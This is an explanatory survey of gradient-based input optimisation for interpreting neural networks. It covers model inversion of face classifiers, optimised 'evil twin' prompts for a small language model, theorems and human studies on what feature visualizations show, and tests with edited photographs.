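### A failed search with structured gradients

A search can also fail even when each gradient along the way looks meaningful. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) plotted input gradients from face-recognition classifiers, taken early and late in a search through an image generator, for two target people. In adversarially trained networks, the gradients traced the eyes, nose, mouth and outline of a face, as research on robust classifiers would suggest.

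One network was trained with a modified loss that interferes with such searches. The standard search produced an image that a separate classifier matched to the right person for only about 10% of targets. Surprisingly, the gradients in all four maps still visibly traced the eyes, nose and mouth. Someone judging by the final images alone would have underestimated what the network encodes about faces.

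For example, suppose one facial pattern in the image is wrong by an amount $e$, and the loss is $50e^2$. The gradient is $100e$ times the pattern. With a step size of 0.02, each step changes $e$ to $e - 0.02 \times 100e = -e$. The gradient map is a clean picture of the pattern at every step, but its sign flips each time and the error stays the same size. A gradient can also have the right shape but be too small to move the image. Smith and colleagues rescaled each map before plotting it, so their maps would not show this. A generator search also loses the part of the gradient that the generator cannot draw.

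Saving a few gradient maps during a run, along with their sizes and the cosine similarity between successive gradients, helps separate these cases. Smith and colleagues caution that such maps describe only the path one search took. A different path might produce other gradients, so an unstructured map doesn't prove the information is missing.

When the gradient itself looks like noise, the relative sizes of its components may be part of the problem. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (Shu, 2026) reconstructs photographs by sending a frozen network's deepest activations backwards through it. At each boundary between stages, the method subtracts each channel's average, divides by its standard deviation, and applies one learned scale and one learned offset. These corrections cannot add edges or shapes, because they treat every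 position in a channel alike.

For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the raw gradient scored 4.8 out of 100 for structural similarity to the photograph, and the corrected version scored 41.7. The backward signals must therefore have contained the spatial detail. The network may not have learned that detail, however, because Shu computes the signals at the photograph itself, whose edges affect which units are active, and even random filters can preserve much of an image.

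### Optimised prompts that look like gibberish

Language models raise the same question in a different form. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token its own embedding. Backpropagation gives a gradient for each embedding, but a small step along it leads to a point that corresponds to no token. The search therefore has to replace whole tokens. It can use the gradient $g$ to estimate the effect of replacing embedding $e$ with $e'$,

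$$\Delta L \approx g^{T}(e' - e)$$

and then run the model on the most promising replacements. The estimate is often poor, since changing a word is a large jump.

Gabrielli, Sestito and Masi (2025), in *Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs*, used a search of this kind on SmolLM-360M, a small language model. They took the beginning of a real sentence and its continuation, and looked for a different beginning that made the same continuation more likely. They call the results "evil twins", a term from Melamed and colleagues (2024). A lower loss means that the model gives the continuation a higher probability:

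| Continuation | Loss after the real beginning | Loss after the optimised one |
|---|---|---|
| "locations in the United" | 5.36 | 5.13 |
| "British Army was divided" | 11.21 | 7.19 |
| "the University of California" | 7.27 | 6.44 |
| "to change the world" | 5.91 | 4.60 |

All four optimised beginnings are ungrammatical strings of word fragments, but they are not random. The string for the British Army contains "British", "Military", "reforms" and "Division". The one for the University of California contains "California" and "Rutgers", another American university. The one for changing the world contains "Global", "feminism" and "agenda". The search seems to have found real associations between words without preserving grammar.

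Four examples are few, and people easily see connections in random words. A fairer test would shuffle many strings and continuations and ask people to match them without knowing the answers. Another test would give the strings to a separately trained language model and check whether it favours the same continuations. This would help distinguish associations that the models share from quirks of SmolLM, much as transfer does for image perturbations. Gabrielli and colleagues report that small changes to such a string usually destroy its effect, which suggests that quirks contribute too.

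An ungrammatical result is weak evidence that the model has not learned grammar. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $4 \times 10^{37}$ strings of eight tokens, and hardly any of them are sentences. Unless the search favours sentences, it will nearly always end at an ungrammatical string, even if the model has learned grammar very well.

Gibberish may also partly reflect how robust the model is, as noise does in images. Gabrielli and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise the language and star rating of product reviews from the internal activations of DistilBERT, a frozen language model. In one version, they rewarded gradients that pointed towards other reviews of the same class, which raised accuracy from 36.5% to 48.1% under the mildest attack they compared and from 8.9% to 25.7% under a strong single-step attack. Ganz and colleagues found the same relationship in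 image classifiers. The attacks on the review classifier changed the activations and not the words, so the result does not establish that aligned gradients would make optimised prompts readable.

One can make the prompts more fluent by adding a prior. If $p(x)$ is the probability that a language model gives to the prompt $x$, the search minimises

$$L(x, y) - \lambda \log p(x)$$

where $y$ is the wanted continuation and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the prior. As with an image generator, some of the result, here the grammar and plausible wording, may come from the prior. Repeating the search with an unrelated continuation as the target would help to show which words depend on the target.

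## What a recognisable result does not show

Suppose optimising an input for "cat" produces a picture with fur, whiskers and pointed ears. The picture shows that an input with these features can get a high cat score. People usually go further and infer that the network relies on them when it classifies photographs of cats. Researchers have tested that inference by comparing how a network processes optimised images and photographs, and by measuring whether optimised images help people predict a network's responses.

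### Do optimised images and photographs take the same path?

Geirhos and colleagues reasoned that if an optimised cat image explains how a network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units in each layer as photographs of cats. They tested Inception-V1, the ImageNet classifier used in *Feature Visualization*. For each of ten randomly chosen classes, they generated ten images that maximised the class score.

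At every layer, they calculated the rank correlation $r$ between the activations that two images caused. They then placed the result for optimised images on a scale set by photographs:

$$\frac{r_{\text{optimised, same class}} - r_{\text{photographs, different classes}}}{r_{\text{photographs, same class}} - r_{\text{photographs, different classes}}}$$

A value of 1 means an optimised cat image resembles cat photographs as closely as they resemble each other, and 0 means it resembles them no more than an aeroplane photograph does.

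The similarity between the two kinds of image stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the network. It rose only in the last third, where some rise is unavoidable because the search had maximised a unit in the final layer. The low values cover many of the middle layers, which *Feature Visualization* describes as detecting parts of objects. If the network detected paws in both kinds of image, one would expect more similarity in those layers.

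Optimised images are unusual inputs, but this alone doesn't explain the result. Geirhos and colleagues recalculated the scale with photographs from two other collections, one containing only objects outside the ImageNet classes. Photographs of the same class still resembled each other much more than optimised images resembled photographs, except in the last few layers.

The position of objects may explain part of the gap, though. The correlation compares activations position by position, and the largest layer has 802,816 activations. Photographers tend to put the cat in the middle, while optimised images often repeat its parts across the frame. Such an image could activate the right channels and still correlate weakly with a photograph. Averaging each channel over all positions before computing the correlation would show how much of the gap remains.

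Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, found that optimised images almost always activated Inception-V1's channels about ten times as strongly as the most activating photographs did. When they stopped the optimisation once the activation matched that of those photographs, the images had little contrast and showed hardly anything meaningful. The recognisable features therefore appeared only at activations far higher than photographs cause.

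*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) gives a similar example from a model that predicts brain activity. An optimised image raised the predicted response of a face-selective brain area about four times as much as a portrait photograph did. According to the paper, this does not mean the model treats the image as a face in any everyday sense.

### What an optimised image can guarantee

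Even a perfect search finds only the input with the highest activation, and a function's maximum says little about its other values. Consider two units that each look at two pixels, with values between 0 and 1:

$$A = 0.1 + 0.9x_1 - 0.1x_2, \qquad B = 0.9 + 0.1x_1 - 0.9x_2$$

Units $A$ and $B$ both reach their maximum of 1 when the first pixel is white and the second black, and their minimum of 0 when the colours are swapped. A search would return the same pictures for both units. But when both pixels are white, $A$ is 0.9 and $B$ is 0.1.

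Geirhos and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem. Let $f$ be a unit's activation, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let every input component also lie between 0 and 1. Suppose that an observer knows exactly which inputs give the lowest and highest activations, $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$, and uses any rule at all to predict $f$ everywhere else. Always guessing the midpoint gives an error of at most

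$$\frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

By the theorem, no rule can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general. For any rule and any unit, there is another unit with the same visualisation for which the rule is wrong by at least this much at some input.

The proof needs only two functions of one variable. Let the minimum lie to the left of the maximum. One function stays at $f_{\min}$ until the halfway point between them, then climbs in a straight line to $f_{\max}$. The other climbs to $f_{\max}$ by the halfway point and stays there. Both have the same minimum and maximum, but at the halfway point they differ by $f_{\max} - f_{\min}$, so any prediction there is wrong by at least half that amount for one of them. A small ReLU network can compute either function.

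Knowing more about the unit helps only if the knowledge is very restrictive:

| What the observer knows about the unit | Can the visualisation guarantee its value on a new input? | Can it guarantee whether the value is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or that it belongs to a trained neural network | No | No |
| It consists of linear pieces, or never changes direction | No | No |
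| It is convex | No, the error can still be a quarter of the range | No |
| It has a known limit on its steepness | No | Only if the limit is small |
| It is linear, with several inputs | No | No |
| It is linear with one input, or constant | Yes | Yes |

The theorem concerns the worst case. It shows that a misleading unit exists, but Geirhos and colleagues leave open whether ordinary training often produces one. The theorem uses the largest error over all possible inputs, most of which look like noise, so a rule could fail the guarantee and still predict responses to photographs well. The theorem also gives no reason to prefer photographs, since the argument extends to showing an observer the few photographs that activate a unit most.

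Changing the search can also help. The original form of activation maximisation fixes only the overall size of the input. For a linear unit, it returns a picture of the unit's weights, so $A$ and $B$ give different pictures.

The theorem suggests that simpler units are easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues checked this for 84 units of Inception-V1, using existing data on how well people could predict each unit's response. They started searches from photographs and measured how sharply the gradient turned between steps. People predicted responses better for units whose gradients turned less at the start, with a rank correlation of −0.36. The relation weakened when they included later steps, and another measure of straightness showed no relation, so the evidence is preliminary.

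Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can deliberately alter it to show misleading visualisations.

### Can people predict a unit's response?

Borowski and colleagues tested how well optimised images help people predict what activates a channel of Inception-V1. Ten people familiar with such networks saw nine images that strongly activated a channel and nine that activated it least. These were either optimised images or photographs. Participants then judged which of two new photographs activated the channel more.

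Participants were right 82% of the time with optimised images and 92% with photographs. Without examples, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs and felt more certain. In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap widened, with 72% correct for optimised images and 91% for photographs. Experts did no better than lay people, and channels that *Feature Visualization* had presented as especially interpretable were not significantly easier than random ones.

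Optimised images therefore do contain information about how units respond to photographs. The theorem allows this, since it rules out a guarantee but not success on particular units. But the comparison favours photographs, because the examples and the correct answer came from the same small set of strongly activating photographs. If a channel detects dogs and most of these photographs show dogs on lawns, a participant can choose the photograph with a lawn and be right. According to *Feature Visualization*, optimised images should help to separate the dog from the lawn, but this task does not measure that benefit.

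In the follow-up study *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether people could tell which part of a photograph activates a unit. They took a photograph that strongly activated the unit and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. For example, someone who knows that a unit responds to dogs' heads should choose the copy in which the dog's head is visible.

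The study involved 323 online participants and two of the researchers themselves, who served as experts. Each participant saw only one kind of example:

| Examples shown | Two different photographs (10 people) | Two covered copies of one photograph (online participants) |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised images | 82% | 68% |
| Photographs | 92% | 66–67% |
| A mixture of both | Not tested | 66–67% |
| None | Close to 50% | 60% |

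Optimised images no longer did worse than photographs, but they did not do significantly better either. Simple rules that ignore the examples did nearly as well. Always choosing the copy with the main object uncovered was right 63% of the time, and so was always choosing the copy whose square hid the more uniform area.

This is direct evidence against the claim that optimised images help people understand causes better than photographs do, at least for this method and network. It is weaker evidence that the images lack the information. Even the two experts did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the online participants, so the task may have been too hard to reveal much. A square of fixed size can't neatly cover an eye or an ear, and accuracy tended to be higher when the two squares differed more in their effect.

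### What newer methods have changed

Both studies used the 2017 method, and newer methods produce clearer images. In *VITAL*, 42 people did a similar prediction task for nine units inside a ResNet50. They were right 95% of the time with VITAL's images, 89% with MACO's and 87% with those made using Fourier coordinates. A separate CLIP model correctly classified 67% of VITAL's ResNet50 class images, 13% of MACO's and 69% of real photographs.

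These results do not show that optimised images now beat photographs, because the prediction task had no group that saw photographs. The 95% also can't be compared with the earlier 92%, because the units and test photographs were different. Because VITAL matches its images to real ones, it could add grass to the image for a beak detector if many of the birds in the real images stand on grass. VITAL reduces this risk by weighting each activation by its estimated contribution to the unit.

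Some other methods use text-guided image generators as priors. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* points out that turning images into a text prompt loses information, and that the loss is worse for units inside a network.

In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) change a photograph instead of building an image from nothing. They strengthen or weaken one feature in a frozen network's representation of the photograph, then use a separately trained decoder to turn the result back into an image. For one bird feature, the photographs that activated it most and least suggested that it responded to pale tail feathers, but it could also have responded to the tail's pose or to the bird being in flight. Strengthening the feature turned the tail white.

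Gu and colleagues tested whether such images add anything to photographs. They asked an AI model, GPT-5.6-Terra, which of two similar photographs activated a feature more. For one network and a collection of bird photographs, the accuracies were:

| Evidence given to the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Strongly activating photographs | 66.3% |
| The same, plus edited images | 68.2% |
| Strongly and weakly activating photographs | 73.0% |
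| The same, plus edited images | 74.8% |

Edited images improved on the two kinds of photographs in seven of eight combinations of network and dataset, by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points. They evidently contain some information that the photographs lack, but in this example adding weakly activating photographs helped more than three times as much. The edits were also imprecise, since changing a single local feature moved its activation in the intended direction only 64% of the time.

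### When a recognisable image exposes a wrong feature

A recognisable image can be most useful when it contains something unexpected. In 2015, Alexander Mordvintsev, Christopher Olah and Mike Tyka of Google published images they had optimised for various classes, starting from noise. The images for "dumbbell" showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached. The researchers suggested that the network might never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it. Their prior mainly required neighbouring pixels to be correlated, which cannot produce an arm, so the arms must have come from the network.

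The arm is stronger evidence than the dumbbell, because someone who knows the target is a dumbbell will readily see one in a vague shape. VITAL acknowledges this problem and reports another study in which people described images without being told the class.

VITAL reports a similarly unexpected feature in ResNet50, where some of the units most relevant to the class "pineapple" appeared to detect groups of fruit. Many training photographs of pineapples show such groups, so the paper treats this as a sign of overfitting.

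A realistic image can also mislead people about which feature a unit detects. Geirhos and colleagues describe a hypothetical unit that responds only to grass, in a network whose training photographs all show cows on grass. If the optimised image shows a realistic cow on grass, people will probably conclude that the unit detects cows. The image would even pass the path comparison, because the network would process it much like the photographs.

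### Testing the hypothesis on real inputs

Defenders of the method reply that an optimised image is a source of hypotheses to check on real data. In *Feature Visualization*, for example, the optimised image for one unit showed eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested that the unit responded to the top of a dog's head. Olah and colleagues then optimised several images together, adding a reward for differences between them. Some had no eyes, and one had upward curves, so they revised the hypothesis to fur texture. Photographs that activated the unit broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur.

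Geirhos and colleagues largely agree with this use. They recommend optimised images for exploring a network but not for confirming a claim about it.

Looking at activating photographs is a useful check, but it can't separate features that always occur together. For that, one has to change the photographs. The hypothesis that a network uses arms to recognise dumbbells could be tested like this:

1. Collect photographs of people holding dumbbells and record the dumbbell score for each.
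2. Paint out the arm in one copy, and a piece of background of the same size in another.
3. Add an arm to photographs of dumbbells on the floor and to photographs without dumbbells. Add a different object of similar size to other copies.
4. Compare the average change in score caused by the arm with the change caused by the control edits.
5. Repeat the test with another way of filling the painted-out area, because a plain patch is itself an unusual input.

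Suppose the average score is 9 with both dumbbell and arm, 6 with the dumbbell alone, 3 with the arm alone and 1 with neither. The arm then adds 3 points when the dumbbell is present and 2 when it is absent, while the dumbbell adds 6 points with the arm and 5 without it. If the control edits hardly change the score, the network uses the arm but relies more on the dumbbell. An optimised image can't show these proportions. In the hypothetical grass example, the same kind of test would show that removing the cow does not change the score.

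*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) shows that changing real photographs has its own weakness. Zhang and McMillan studied the insertion test, which adds a photograph's pixels to a blank image in order of supposed importance and records how quickly the network recognises the class. They used gradient descent to find the order that gave the best result. This order beat those from every other method they compared, but its highest-ranked pixels formed scattered, noisy patterns.

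They then tested whether the network recognised these partial images in the same way as the full photograph. For each photograph, they switched off the internal channels that mattered most to the original prediction, one by one, until the class probability halved. With those channels off, the optimised order still kept about 80% of its insertion score in convolutional networks, so the partial images had evidently produced the class prediction largely through other channels. Blocking gradient updates that pushed internal activations away from their values on the full photograph reduced this reliance on other channels.

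Painting an arm in or out could also change the dumbbell score through channels that the network does not need for ordinary dumbbell photographs, although the editor has far less freedom to find such a route than an optimiser choosing among thousands of pixels. The same check can detect this. If adding an arm raises the score just as much with the important channels switched off, the arm works mainly through the other channels. Comparing unedited photographs of held dumbbells with photographs of dumbbells on a rack avoids artificial inputs. But the two sets will also differ in background, lighting and size, so this comparison can support the test with edited photographs, not replace it.
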